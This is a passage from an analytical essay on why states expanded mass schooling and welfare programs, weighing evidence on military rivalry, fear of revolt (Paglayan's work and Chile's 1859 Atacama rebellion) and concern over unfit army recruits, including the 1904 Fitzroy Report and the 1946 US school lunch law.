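The effect of a rival in this equation is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 D$, so it can differ between regimes. Rivalry was associated with extra primary enrollment of 0.9 percent of the population in a fairly autocratic state and 2.3 percent in a fairly democratic one. Average enrollment was 10.5 percent of the population. In a country of ten million, that is 1,050,000 pupils, and a rival would be associated with another 90,000 in the autocracy or 230,000 in the democracy. For comparison, French enrollment rose by about 2.5 percent of the population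 between 1870 and 1912. The coefficient on democracy itself was negative, so without a rival, more democratic countries tended to enroll fewer children, other things being equal.

Whatever led a government to build schools might also have led it into rivalries. An ambitious nationalist regime, for example, could pick quarrels with its neighbors and open schools in the same decade. Aghion and colleagues tried to get around this by using rivalries between a country's neighbors and third countries. A quarrel between Germany and Russia, say, might alarm Denmark even though Denmark had no part in it. They found the same pattern, with a larger estimated effect of rivalry on enrollment. This is a sensible check, but neighbors' quarrels can affect schools in other ways. They can disrupt trade, and if Germany improves its schools because of Russia, Denmark may copy them without feeling threatened.

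### How firm the result is

In their 2014 draft, Aghion and colleagues concluded that their results suggested a causal relationship. In the published version, they make no firm causal claim, and in the abstract they describe investments in education as "associated with" military threats. The change was wise, partly because of a statistical problem that they report themselves. French enrollment barely changed between 1890 and 1891, and the rivalry with Germany did not change, so the second year of data adds very little information. Researchers deal with this by clustering the standard errors, which allows for the possibility that observations from the same country are not independent. When Aghion and colleagues clustered by country over the whole period and included their control variables, the estimates were no longer statistically significant. The true effect may still be as large as they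 estimated, but the data contain far fewer independent cases than country-years, and chance could have produced a similar pattern.

Enrollment is also an imperfect measure of a state's aims, because parents decide whether their children go to school. Japan's government wanted all children to attend school in 1872, but only about a quarter enrolled.

Aghion and colleagues also found that education raised a country's chance of winning later wars. *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) points out that this analysis does not directly test how education leads to victory. Schooled soldiers might fight better, or they might come from countries that can afford better artillery.

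Other researchers have mostly studied related questions. The economics database IDEAS lists dozens of works that cite *Education and military rivalry*, but none is described in its title as a replication or direct retest. The closest support comes from *Threats to Territorial Integrity, National Mass Schooling, and Linguistic Commonality* (2015), which argues that leaders have stronger reasons to build a common national identity when a foreign state might conquer their territory or back a secession there. This threat is slightly different, because a province whose people speak the enemy's language may be worth schooling to keep it from changing sides, even if its men never make good soldiers.

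### Why democracies might respond more

Oddly, democracies generally enrolled fewer children but responded more strongly to rivals. Aghion and colleagues built a model that reproduces both findings, and their data also supported its prediction about spending on physical infrastructure. A simpler illustration, separate from their model, shows how democracies could respond more strongly.

Suppose that a country's chance of winning a war is $se$, where $s$ is how well schooled its soldiers are and $e$ is how hard they fight. Victory preserves something worth $V$, such as the country's revenue and its right to govern itself, and ordinary people enjoy a fraction $d$ of it. That fraction is larger in a democracy. If fighting costs them $e^2/2$ in effort and danger, and they act together, they choose $e = sdV$. The chance of winning is then $s^2dV$. If war comes with probability $q$ and victory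 is worth $G$ to the government, a little more schooling has a military value of

$$2\,q\,d\,s\,V\,G.$$

The military value of schooling is proportional to the threat $q$ times the people's stake in victory $d$. The stake matters because soldiers who intend to desert won't use their training. Schooling has no military value in any regime that faces no threat. Under the same threat, it is two and a half times as valuable when $d$ is one half as when $d$ is one fifth.

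Autocrats have less reason to educate their soldiers, because they can make men with no stake in a war fight by shooting deserters. They also have a reason to avoid mass schooling, since people who can read orders can also read pamphlets opposing the regime. Japan's leaders knowingly accepted this risk because they thought an ignorant population was more dangerous to their plans.

To explain why democracies might enroll fewer children when no enemy is near, the 2014 draft mentions a study of Brazil in which poor voters preferred immediate cash to public spending on primary schools. A family that needs food this month may reasonably put schooling second. If this preference is typical, a democratic government without a rival has less reason to build schools than one might expect, and a threat would change its priorities more.

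### Prussia's plans before the war

Prussia is the standard example of schools built for war. Frederick II made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, the year the Seven Years War ended, but the historian James Melton found that the king had already approved similar plans in 1754, two years before the war began. Melton traces Frederick's interest in schooling to peasant rebellions in the 1740s and 1750s.

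The earlier plans rule out the Seven Years War as the origin of Prussian compulsory schooling, but rivalry could still explain it. Prussia had seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740, fought two wars to keep it, and had every reason to expect a third. The two states were at peace in 1754 but still count as rivals under Aghion and colleagues' definition. (Their data begin in 1830, so the Prussian decree does not affect the regression either way.) The stronger objection to the rivalry explanation is that Frederick wanted rural schools to teach mainly religion, morals and contentment with village life, which a king might want even without a military threat.

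France was at peace with its neighbors when it passed the Guizot Law of 1833, which required the building of boys' schools. The new schools did spread the French language. Military rivalry is an even less likely explanation for Latin America, where wars between states made up only about a quarter of all wars between 1810 and 1900. Civil wars were much more common, and they also tended to precede an expansion of schooling. Foreign threats led some states to adopt mass schooling, and were probably an important cause in Europe and Japan, but many states adopted it without them.

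### Why ordinary people have to fight

Rulers fought for centuries without teaching their soldiers to read. Alesina, Reich and Riboni use a model to explain why this changed. In the model, an elite can motivate soldiers by promising them money if they win, or by giving the population public services that people would lose if a foreign government took over.

A state can motivate a small army with money. Spoils worth 10 million coins come to 1,000 coins each for 10,000 mercenaries, but only 10 coins each for a million conscripts. A national school system is worth about the same to each soldier's family regardless of the army's size, so it becomes the cheaper way to motivate soldiers as the army grows. Public services motivate soldiers only if they differ from what the enemy would provide. A road is just as useful under foreign rule, but a school that teaches in the local language might not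 survive it. In the model, an elite that needs only a small army spends nothing on nation-building, because soldiers who fight for pay fight equally hard whatever they think of the country.

Historical army sizes fit this story fairly well. France called up 65,000 men for a campaign in 1498 and 700,000 in 1812, and 8 million served in the First World War. Primary schooling spread in the same century that armies became too large for governments to pay soldiers enough to risk their lives, but many other things grew in that century too. Alesina and colleagues use this kind of history to illustrate their model, not to test it.

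Even a mass army doesn't guarantee good schools, because an elite can also get people to fight by teaching them to hate the enemy. In the model, the elite chooses this when the state is too poor to offer much or when the enemy's public services are better than its own. Teaching hatred costs little, so the elite can keep more of the revenue for itself.

Military rivalry therefore gives a state reason to school its population only if many ordinary people would have to fight and their skill or willingness would make a difference. A state that relies on a small professional force, as many have since the decline of mass armies, can select the few people it needs and train them well. It would then have no military reason to build village schools, even if its rival were as dangerous as ever.

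## Schooling to teach obedience

Frederick II worried about peasant revolts and wanted village schools to keep Prussia's peasants contented. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks many other rulers had the same fear. In *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan (2022) argues that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after mass violence because they hoped to raise children who would not rebel. She treats internal conflict as one cause among several in the article, alongside industry and military rivalry, but as the main cause in her later book, *Raised to Obey* (2024). If she is right, a state that fears rebellion may have reason to school people even when nobody needs their labor.

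### Why a revolt might lead to schools

Paglayan assumes that elites want to stay in power and that they can use force against rebels, buy them off with concessions, or teach the next generation not to rebel. The first two can work within months. A school costs money every year and does little for public order until its pupils grow up, so in peaceful times most of the elite sees no reason to pay for it.

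A large revolt can change rulers' minds in two ways. They learn that ordinary people are more dangerous than they had supposed, and they may also learn that force is unreliable, because troops can't reach a remote province or the police join the rebels. In France, members of the National Guard joined popular revolts in the early 1830s, and parliament passed the Guizot Law soon afterwards. Proposals for state schooling had usually existed for years before anyone acted on them. In an interview, *What Are Schools For?*, Paglayan said that the available resources don't change after unrest, but rulers suddenly want to spend them on education.

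Nineteenth-century reformers expected schools to produce order in three ways. Teachers would persuade poor children that happiness came from accepting what they had. They would also punish lying, stealing and speaking out of turn, and praise children who sat still, so that pupils learned that obeying was in their interest. Finally, after years of following timetables and marching silently to the break room, people would comply out of habit.

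In 1768 the Prussian education reformer Johann Felbiger wrote a teachers' manual with answers that every pupil had to memorize. Kling's *Obedience School*, a review of Paglayan's book, includes some of them. Pupils recited that a ruler's power comes from God, that subjects must obey even a ruler of another religion, and that resisting authority is rebellion against the divine order. The point about religion mattered because Protestant Prussia had just acquired many Catholic subjects in Silesia. Felbiger thought persuasion worked better than force, because people who believed they ought to obey would do so even when nobody was there to make them.

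Village schools also deliberately taught less than town schools. According to the Cato Institute's review of *Raised to Obey*, they withheld skills that might have encouraged children to move to the cities. Large landowners also worried about losing laborers, but English landlords kept school taxes low, while Frederick built schools that taught very little. So the need for cheap labor probably influenced even the schools that look most like instruments of political control.

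Strict discipline alone is weak evidence of a political motive. The Cato Institute's reviewer points out that teachers may enforce obedience simply because they can't teach a room full of energetic children without it, and that a school can teach both patriotism and arithmetic. A catechism about the divine right of rulers is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to explain by the need to keep order in class.

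### Enrollment after civil wars

To test whether schooling usually expanded after revolts, Paglayan collected primary enrollment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. She used civil wars as her measure of revolt, partly because other researchers had already listed them, so she could not unconsciously pick revolts that suited her theory. Civil wars were also a hard test of the theory, because earlier work implied that they should reduce schooling or leave it unchanged.

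Twenty-three of the countries had a civil war that involved the state, with enrollment data from before and after. Paglayan took the first such war in each country and estimated

$$Y_{it} = c_i + y_t + \sum_{n}\beta_n I^{n}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

$Y_{it}$ is the percentage of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school in country $i$ and year $t$. $c_i$ and $y_t$ serve the same purpose as in the rivalry regression. $I^{n}_{it}$ is 1 if year $t$ is $n$ years after the start of country $i$'s war, and $n$ is negative for years before it. Each $\beta_n$ is therefore the change in enrollment relative to the year before the war, minus the change in countries that had not yet had a war.

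The estimates are close to zero for the ten years before a war, so enrollment in these countries was not already rising faster than in others. The estimates climb after the war. In the 12 of the 23 countries that were nondemocratic before, during and after the war, the war raised enrollment by an estimated 11.2 percentage points within 20 years, from a prewar average of 20 percent. The prewar average for all 23 was 34 percent. Actual enrollment in the 12 rose from 20 to 32 percent, so by this estimate the war caused nearly all the growth. That seems high, because schooling was spreading in most of Europe and Latin America anyway.

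Banking crises were not followed by a similar increase, so the pattern is probably not just what follows any national emergency. The pattern also did not depend on wars that brought liberals to power. But Paglayan warns that she cannot be sure the wars caused the increase. Countries that had a civil war often went through other large economic and political changes at about the same time, and 12 cases are too few to separate the effects. Enrollment also depends partly on parents, as in the rivalry study.

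It is also unclear how much national governments controlled schooling at the time. *Human capital in Europe, 1830s–1930s* (Cappelli et al., 2023) found that around 1850, European regions with similar levels of education formed clusters that crossed national borders. National institutions had become an important influence only by the early twentieth century. *Can school centralization foster human capital accumulation?* (Cappelli and Vasta, 2019) reports that Italy's primary schools were fully decentralized until 1911. Even if fear led the national government to pass a school law before then, local authorities had to carry it out.

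### The rebel province of Atacama

Studying Chile's civil war of 1859 avoids some of these problems, because Paglayan could count the schools that the central government maintained in each province. Before the war, Chile had left primary schooling mostly to its municipalities. Domingo Sarmiento, an exiled Argentine politician, had argued since the 1840s that schools would cure the masses of their taste for violence, and the government sent him abroad to study foreign schools. But bills for a national system failed in Congress in 1843 and 1849.

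In January 1859, radical liberals in Atacama, a mining province in the north, led a popular rebellion against President Manuel Montt. They wanted lower taxes on copper and silver exports, a weaker presidency and less Church involvement in the state. At first they outnumbered the government's forces four to one, but they made a tactical mistake and lost in May.

The next year, Congress passed the law it had refused to pass. The law made public primary schools free, gave the central government responsibility for most of their funding and inspection, and created a national curriculum that emphasized religion and morals. The government began to implement the law in 1863, and over the following decade enrollment rose from 12.3 to 19 percent of children.

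Atacama got far more of the new schools than other provinces. Paglayan compared it with a combination of other provinces and estimated that it would have had 26 percent fewer schools without the rebellion. The government quickly suppressed revolts in four other provinces, and then built hardly more schools there than in provinces that had not rebelled.

Other explanations for favoring Atacama fit the evidence less well. Appeasement is an unlikely motive, because the rebels had wanted less Church influence and got heavily Catholic schools under an ultraconservative minister. School inspectors also kept reporting that parents were indifferent to schooling, so officials had little reason to think new schools would be popular. If the government had wanted better miners, it should have built just as many schools in neighboring Coquimbo, which also had copper and silver, but it built fewer there.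 Neither a foreign war nor high revenue explains the sharpest increase, which came in 1864, a year before Chile's war with Spain and after five years of falling national revenue.

Montt's speeches to Congress changed too. In 1857 and 1858 he mentioned primary schools briefly and with satisfaction. A month after the war he blamed the disorder on the "evil passions and ignorance of the masses" and told Congress that a system of common schools was its most urgent task. He may have believed this, or seen a chance to pass a law he already wanted. Either way, he expected fear of another rebellion to persuade Congress.

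This is good evidence, but the comparison rests on a single province. Coquimbo counts as easily defeated because the rebel troops, weapons and leaders came mainly from Atacama, even though two of the war's important battles took place in Coquimbo. The rebellion's leaders were also local notables who disliked export taxes, and lessons in Christian doctrine were unlikely to change their view of the taxes. The schools make more sense as a way to make it harder for future rebel leaders to recruit followers.

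### What democracy added

Most of these governments did not have to win a broad popular vote. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan 2021) used data on 109 countries over 200 years and found that democratization had, on average, little or no effect on primary enrollment. This is evidence against the common view that democracy brought schools to the poor.

A simple voting model explains why. Suppose 60 percent of families already have a school when a country becomes democratic. The voter in the middle, whose support decides elections, has one too, so expansion would mean paying taxes for other people's schools. If only 30 percent have one, that voter gains from expansion and will support it. In an earlier draft of the same study, Paglayan (2020) reports that democratization could expand schooling where most people had lacked it. But in three-fourths of the countries that democratized,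 a majority already had access.

The United States does not fit Paglayan's account well. Zimmerman (2025), in *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, notes that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for common schools began. The American Civil War, though enormous, did not produce the state school-building that Paglayan finds elsewhere. Southern states began to set up school systems afterwards, but under pressure from newly enfranchised African Americans. Once most Black Southerners had lost the vote, philanthropists did more of the building than state officials. Zimmerman adds that many of the people American reformers thought dangerous wanted schools for themselves because they expected education to improve their lives.

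Paglayan's result concerns only whether democracy raised enrollment. Voters may still protect schools that they did nothing to create.

### Whether obedience lessons work

Paglayan claims only that rulers hoped schools would make people more obedient, not that schools did so. Revolts still occurred in the most famous examples. In France, enrollment rose from 32 percent in 1832 to 71 percent by the end of the July Monarchy, the regime that passed Guizot's law. (Galor and Moav give a much lower figure, about half in 1850, so the exact level is uncertain.) Parisians overthrew the regime in 1848, when the first children to start school under the law were about 20. Prussia had a revolution the same year, 85 years after Frederick's decree, and Chile had another civil war in 1891. There might, however, have been more revolts without the schools.

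Changes in what schools teach provide a better test of whether schooling teaches obedience. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) studied new textbooks that Chinese provinces introduced in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favorably and were more skeptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed. Another attempt backfired. Several American states banned German from their schools after the First World War, and *Backlash* (Fouka, 2020) found that the German-Americans affected were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

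Whether schooling teaches obedience also depends on the teachers. Matus (2025), in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, complains that Paglayan treats them as mere functionaries. Czech-language schools under Austria-Hungary helped revive Czech culture, and Romanian teachers resisted Spiru Haret's reforms. Zimmerman, who teaches education and history, argues that children often ignore moral lectures.

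So the lessons can change opinions, at least in a state with tight control of its textbooks, but whether they prevent revolts is much less certain. Whether a state provides schooling for this purpose depends more on whether its rulers believe the lessons prevent revolts than on whether they actually do. Because an elite can't find out how many revolts it would have faced without the lessons, it could pay for useless ones for a century or abandon effective ones after a single uprising.

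### Cheaper ways to keep order

How much obedience lessons are worth to an elite depends on what else keeps order. Suppose $p$ is the chance of a revolt over a generation, $L$ is what the elite would lose in one, and $s$ is the fraction of revolts that schooling prevents. Police and informers would already prevent a fraction $r$. If the two work independently, schools are worth

$$s\,(1-r)\,p\,L$$

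to the elite, and it will build them if this is more than they cost. (This is an illustration, not Paglayan's own model.) Wages appear nowhere in it. Say that the chance of revolt is 10 percent, the elite would lose a billion coins, and schools would prevent half of all revolts. With no effective police, schools are worth 50 million coins. If the police can already prevent nine revolts in ten, they are worth 5 million. An elite that could build the schools for 20 million would do it in the first case and not in the second.

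Labor-replacing AI could raise or lower $p$, because people without jobs cannot strike but might have more to be angry about and more time to organize. It would probably raise $L$, because the owners of the machines would have more to lose. Even if both $p$ and $L$ were high, schools might not be worth building if $r$ were close to 1.

Atacama is the closest thing to evidence that governments treat force as a substitute for schools. The Chilean government built schools where force had almost failed, and built few where force had worked quickly. Surveillance that identified organizers before they could gather a crowd would make every province easy to defeat. It would also weaken Felbiger's case for persuasion, which was that people who had learned to obey would do so when nobody was watching. One nineteenth-century war is limited evidence for this prediction, and a government might still prefer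 loyal citizens to frightened ones, if only because it needs people to run the surveillance. But it seems fairly clear that surveillance would give governments less reason to build schools to teach obedience.

Persuasion could also become cheaper. Prussia and Chile had to train teachers and send them to villages because they had no other way to reach a child every day for years. A government that could reach each child through a phone might not need school buildings or teachers. But software that taught loyalty could also teach arithmetic at almost no extra cost, so people might end up better educated under a government that relied on cheap persuasion than under one that relied on cheap surveillance. It is hard to know whether software could instill habits as well as a strict classroom does.

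Rulers who still wanted schools to teach obedience would pay for only a narrow kind of education. Prussian village schools taught far less than pupils needed to find work in town, and rulers who want obedience have often distrusted anything more advanced. After the 1973 coup in Chile, Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship steadily cut the number of college places for new students, partly for political control, according to *Dictatorship, Higher Education and Social Mobility*. Counties where college enrollment fell more voted more strongly against Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite. The cuts may therefore have reduced support for the regime, which would give rulers a reason to leave existing schools and universities alone even if they would not build new ones.

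Paglayan thinks governments added job training to the political purpose of schooling from about the middle of the twentieth century. If there were no jobs to train for, the political purpose would remain, and so would one she mentions only in passing, keeping children off the streets. A government worried about millions of idle young people might value that more than anything in the curriculum, and it would have reason to keep them in school well past 14.

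## Fit recruits, war and the growth of health and welfare programs

A government that may need children as future soldiers has more reason to care about their teeth and diet than one that only wants its schools to teach obedience. In 1828 the Prussian general Heinrich Wilhelm von Horn warned the king that textile mills in the Rhineland employed so many children that the region was supplying fewer soldiers. His complaint led to a law that banned factory work for children under nine. War later gave governments a reason to pay for school meals, pensions and unemployment benefits, some of which went to people who would never be soldiers.

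### Before, during and after a war

Obinger (2020), in *Conscription, the Military, and Welfare State Development*, describes several ways in which mass armies may have enlarged welfare states. The pressures varied roughly with the stage of a war and led to different kinds of provision. Before a war, armies worried about the number and health of future soldiers. During it, governments needed the loyalty of the people they sent to fight, and afterwards those people expected something in return for their "blood tax".

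Before a war, conscription gave governments health statistics they had never had, because army doctors examined a large part of each year's young men. Doctors failed 51 percent of the men they examined in Switzerland in 1878 and 70 percent in Austria-Hungary in 1912. Joachim Heer, the main architect of Switzerland's Factory Act of 1877, justified its ban on child labor partly as a way to keep the country able to defend itself. Governments also wanted more children. French politicians' fear that Germany would outnumber France sped up the introduction of family allowances.

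Governments at war have little money to spare for welfare, and social spending stagnated or fell in many countries during the world wars. Governments offered workers influence and promises instead. A German law of 1916 obliged men aged 17 to 60 to work in the arms industry, but it also gave labor representatives seats on arbitration boards. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg said Germany could not win the war with the working class against it. In 1942 Britain published the Beveridge Report, a plan for social insurance after the war. Nazi Germany promised its people the biggest welfare state in the world but never built it.

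Workers could win such concessions partly because a strike in an arms factory could stop the supply of shells. This part of states' wartime motive for funding health and welfare programs therefore depended on their need for workers as well as soldiers.

The wars also left governments with far more money and staff. The top rate of income tax rose from 7 to 77 percent in the United States during the First World War, and from 2 to 50 percent in France by 1919. Once the fighting stopped, governments could spend part of the new revenue on civilians.

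After a war, the state has to decide what it owes the people who fought. Germany's new republic had to care for 1.5 million disabled ex-servicemen, half a million war widows and almost 2 million orphans after the First World War (Starke 2018, *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century*). It spent as much as a fifth of its budget on veterans. Benefits for veterans could also spread to civilians. Britain gave discharged soldiers a temporary unemployment payment in 1918 and soon extended it to civilians. In 1920 it introduced almost universal unemployment insurance, largely because ministers feared what would happen when the payments ended.

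A state's debt to its veterans remains even if it no longer needs them. Even a purely self-interested government might honor it, because veterans know how to fight and could turn against the government, and because future recruits will remember how the state treated earlier ones.

### Britain's rejected volunteers

Britain had no conscription until 1916, so its army relied on volunteers. During the Boer War in South Africa (1899–1902), many volunteers were too small or too sick to serve. In industrial cities such as York, Leeds and Sheffield, nearly half of those examined between 1897 and 1901 failed the examination. General Sir Frederick Maurice then wrote that only two of every five men who wanted to enlist were effective soldiers two years later. In 1903 the government appointed a committee to investigate. The historian John Burnett attributes this decision to fear for national safety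 rather than concern for public health.

The Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration's *Fitzroy Report (1904)* prints the army's figures for the ten years from 1893 to 1902:

| | Men | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| Examined by army doctors | 679,703 | 100% |
| Rejected as medically unfit | 234,914 | 34.6% |
| Passed, but broke down within three months | 5,849 | 0.9% |
| Discharged as invalids within two years | 14,259 | 2.1% |

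Together the failures come to about 37.6 percent, far below Maurice's 60 percent. Maurice had added a guess for the men whom recruiting sergeants turned away before a doctor saw them, because nobody had counted them. For 60 percent to be right, sergeants would have had to turn away about 380,000 men in ten years.

The figures also don't show that the nation's health was getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians pointed out that rejections had fallen from 42 percent in 1891 to 34 percent in 1902. But the fall is weak evidence that health was improving, because from 1897 the army told sergeants to turn away obviously unfit men before the examination. Standards for teeth also kept changing. The Spectator (1904) reported that rejections for "various ailments" rose from 16.3 percent in 1900 to 24.77 percent in the first nine months of 1903. It suggested that the percentage could change noticeably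 if two or three doctors with strong views on teeth were moved to other duties.

An even bigger problem was who volunteered. When jobs were plentiful, the army attracted mostly men no employer wanted, and the general who had run recruiting described many of them as "Rubbish". By contrast, of 90 factory workers in Glasgow who applied to the army or navy, 85 passed. The committee concluded that judging the nation's health from rejected recruits was like judging its morals from criminal statistics. German conscription rejected only 16 percent of the men liable to serve. Even so, one medical witness thought that, given who volunteered in Britain, getting good soldiers out of 40 percent of them was better evidence of good national physique than the German figures were. Yet in the early years of the German Empire, doctors had found 54 percent of the men they examined unfit, so "unfit" clearly did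 not always mean the same thing.

Sir William Taylor, head of the army's medical service, had helped start the alarm with a memorandum, but he told the committee that there were no data to show a decline. He still thought the existing level of unfitness was bad enough to justify an inquiry. Politicians acted on the scare even though it rested on poor statistics, and their response is what matters for judging their motives.

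### School meals and school doctors

The Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration recommended that every school authority be required to arrange medical inspections of its pupils. It was more cautious about meals, calling free meals for all a "somewhat dangerous doctrine". It wanted charities to supply the food and schools to organize the serving, with public money used only where charity could not cope. Most witnesses who favored feeding children argued that it was cruel and wasteful to teach them while they were hungry. The military purpose is plainest in the committee's advice that boys who had left school should attend classes with drill, and perhaps rifle practice, so that they could become soldiers with little further training.

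Nobody knew how many children were hungry. One school inspector estimated 122,000 in London, or 16 percent of elementary school pupils, while the London School Board thought there were no more than 10,000. In notes on the *Fitzroy Report (1904)*, Gillard (2019) treats the higher figure as established, but that figure is based on the assumption that every child who took a charity meal would otherwise have been underfed.

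Charities had been feeding pupils long before the Boer War. According to Alan Finch, more than 150 organizations did so in London, some from the 1860s, and by 1902 they were feeding about 20,000 children a week. Teachers had started many of these schemes with their own money. The war may have helped turn school meals from a charity into a public service, but it can't have created the idea.

Even then, the law on school meals came from the labor movement. Trade unions and the Labour Representation Committee, the forerunner of the Labour Party, held conferences on the subject in January 1905. After the 1906 election a new Labour MP, W. T. Wilson, introduced the bill that became the Education (Provision of Meals) Act, which allowed but did not require local authorities to provide meals. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the bill barred public spending on the food itself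 except under one clause. By 1910–11 only about a hundred authorities, less than a third, had used the Act. *The School Doctor and School Feeding (1916)*, a medical journal article, criticized the many officials who treated the meals as poor relief and judged the parents instead of examining the child.

The Education (Administrative Provisions) Act of 1907 required authorities to arrange medical inspections in elementary schools and allowed them to arrange treatment.

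The poor health of recruits explains fairly well why a Conservative government ordered an inquiry in 1903, but it explains the meals law less well. A Labour member proposed that law under a Liberal government, four years after the war had ended. A state that badly wanted stronger soldiers would presumably have made the meals compulsory and paid for them. In 1908 the same government introduced pensions for poor people over 70, who were too old to fight. Fear for the empire probably helped the reformers mainly by giving them an argument that people indifferent to hungry children would accept.

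The argument returned during the First World War. In *The Future of School Medical Inspection (1916)*, a school doctor wrote that inspection could have prevented many of the defects that led the army to reject men. *Great Task Ahead (1920)* reported that medical boards had examined 2.5 million men in 1917–18 and found only one in three to be of normal health and strength for his age. One in ten was permanently unfit for any service. These men were also a poor sample, because many of the fittest were already in the army and most of those examined were too old to have benefited from the 1907 Act. Prime Minister David Lloyd George nevertheless used the army's medical grades when he said in Manchester that Britain could not run "an A-1 empire with a C-3 population". Parliament created a Ministry of Health in 1919.

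### The American school lunch

The United States wrote the military motive into law in the National School Lunch Act of 1946, which declares it the policy of Congress, "as a measure of national security", to safeguard children's health. General Lewis Hershey, who ran the draft during the Second World War, had told Congress that poor nutrition contributed to many rejections.

The Act's second purpose, stated in the same sentence, is to encourage Americans to eat more of the country's farm products. The federal government had been buying surplus food and sending it to schools since the 1930s, when farmers could not sell their crops. Congress put the new program under the Department of Agriculture, which worked more with farmers than with the military.

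The way the program worked also fits the farmers' interest better. If the aim was to prevent malnutrition in future recruits, the poorest children should have come first. But in 1968 *Their Daily Bread*, a report by a group of women's organizations, found that fewer than 2 million of about 50 million schoolchildren got free or reduced-price lunches. Most children who ate the lunches paid for them, and many schools in poor areas had no kitchen. The security clause shows that Congress thought defense was a good reason to offer for the program, but not that the program would have failed without it.

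### How much difference the Second World War made

Laws and speeches can't show whether war increased welfare spending overall. To find out, Obinger and Schmitt (2017), in *The impact of the Second World War on postwar social spending*, compared 18 Western countries. For each year from 1950 to 1980 they estimated, in simplified form,

$$S_i = a + bW_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i.$$

$S_i$ is country $i$'s social spending as a percentage of GDP, and $W_i$ is an index of how severely the war affected it, based on how long the country was involved, its casualties, its economic gains or losses, and whether there was fighting on its territory. The controls are income per person, how many people are elderly, how much the country trades, how many of its ministers belong to left-wing parties, and how long it has had a welfare state.

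According to Starke, one extra unit on the index, roughly the difference between Norway and Italy, raised social spending by 1.14 percent of GDP. That was about 13 percent of average spending in the early 1950s, which was 8.5 percent of GDP. The effect was statistically significant until the late 1960s and had practically disappeared by 1980.

Part of this increase paid for benefits to war victims. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, report that war victims received between zero and more than 30 percent of all social spending in 1950, depending on the country. A pension for a soldier's widow counts in $S_i$ just as a new hospital for civilians does. As widows and disabled veterans died, this spending would have fallen even if no law had changed, which may be one reason the effect faded. Obinger and colleagues say that civilian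 spending also rose. However, *The Impact of War on Welfare State Development in Germany* finds that the world wars affected the German welfare state mainly through special benefits for veterans and victims, and only indirectly through the main social insurance programs.

The sample is also very small, with each yearly regression using 18 countries to estimate seven numbers. Obinger and Schmitt also pooled the years, but as in the study of military rivalry, extra years from the same countries add little information. Several of the countries that suffered most, including Germany, Austria and Belgium, already had high social spending before the war. Controlling for the age of the welfare state should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this difference.

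The evidence that war affected the timing of reforms is stronger. *World war and welfare legislation in western countries (2019)* examined the first laws and major reforms in pensions, sickness and maternity benefits, unemployment benefits and family allowances. It found that the world wars explained the timing of these changes better than a country's type of government or level of economic development did. *War and the adoption of family allowances*, a separate study of 18 countries by Obinger and Schmitt, found that governments were more likely to introduce these allowances during the Second World War and just after it. These results don't show how many of the programs would have come ten years later anyway. Starke cites the historian David Edgerton, who argues that Britain's welfare state was much less of a wartime invention than Britons believe, because national insurance already existed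 and the main addition in the 1940s was health services.

### Neutral countries and labor movements

Sweden has not fought a war since 1814, yet it built one of the most generous welfare states in the world, so fighting a war is clearly not necessary for building one. But neutral countries had also called up soldiers and prepared for invasion. Sweden introduced an allowance for the families of mobilized men in 1939 and later turned it into a general family allowance. Switzerland modeled the public pensions it adopted in 1946 on its wartime scheme for replacing servicemen's lost wages. Neutral countries avoided battles and bombing but still faced a military threat, so they are not evidence of what states do without one.

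Obinger acknowledges in *Military and Welfare State* that most explanations of the welfare state start with industrialization, labor movements and democracy. Sweden's Social Democrats led the government almost without a break from 1932 to 1976, which probably explains far more of the country's welfare spending than the mobilization of 1939 does. Switzerland was also neutral, but it had a weaker left and relied more on private and occupational schemes.

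Japan is the best case for the war thesis. It had no significant labor movement, but after 40 percent of young men failed the draft examination in 1935, the army lobbied for a welfare ministry. The government set one up in 1938, and national health insurance quickly followed. But after the war, Japan still relied heavily on private provision. It seems that generals could start programs without help from the left, but that large public programs also needed strong left-wing parties.

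It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because war strengthened the others. Governments that had sent millions of poor men to fight found it difficult to refuse them the vote, and wartime governments accepted trade unions as negotiating partners. When Obinger and Schmitt control for left-wing parties in government, they may be removing some of the war's effect. But if labor movements were the main cause, welfare states would depend even more on the need for workers, since unions get their power mainly from the ability to strike.

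### Recruit fitness today

American officials still cite unfit recruits to argue for health policy. A 2020 Pentagon study estimated that 77 percent of Americans aged 17 to 24 would not qualify for military service without a waiver, up from 71 percent in an earlier estimate. Being overweight was the only obstacle for 11 percent of young people, drug and alcohol use for 8 percent, and medical or physical problems for 7 percent. Another 44 percent had more than one disqualifying problem. As in 1904, the figure depends partly on the army's rules, since past drug use or a childhood diagnosis can disqualify someone who is now healthy.

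President Trump cited the 77 percent figure in the February 2025 order that created the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a government body on chronic disease. In July 2025 another order brought back the Presidential Fitness Test for schoolchildren and listed military readiness among its reasons. The federal dietary guidelines of January 2026 also warn that diet-related disease disqualifies many young people from service. The guidelines could affect what children eat, because school lunches have to follow them.

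In March 2025 the Department of Agriculture canceled about $660 million that would have helped schools and child care centers buy local food. In July a budget law cut federal spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, by roughly $900 billion over ten years. Medicaid covers many of the children whom the Pentagon might later want to recruit. If the need for fit recruits were a strong motive for funding these programs, such cuts should have been harder to make.

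The 77 percent is also less of a problem for the armed forces than it sounds. If 23 percent of young people qualify, roughly 8 million are eligible, and the services need only about 150,000 new active-duty recruits a year. They mostly lack qualified people who want to join. The army can also deal with unfitness one applicant at a time. Since 2022 it has run a course of up to 90 days for people who narrowly miss its standards for body fat or test scores, and about a quarter of its 2024 recruits went through it. Putting a volunteer through a few months of diet and exercise costs far less than feeding and treating a whole generation of children from the age of five.

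## What happened to provision when armies needed fewer people

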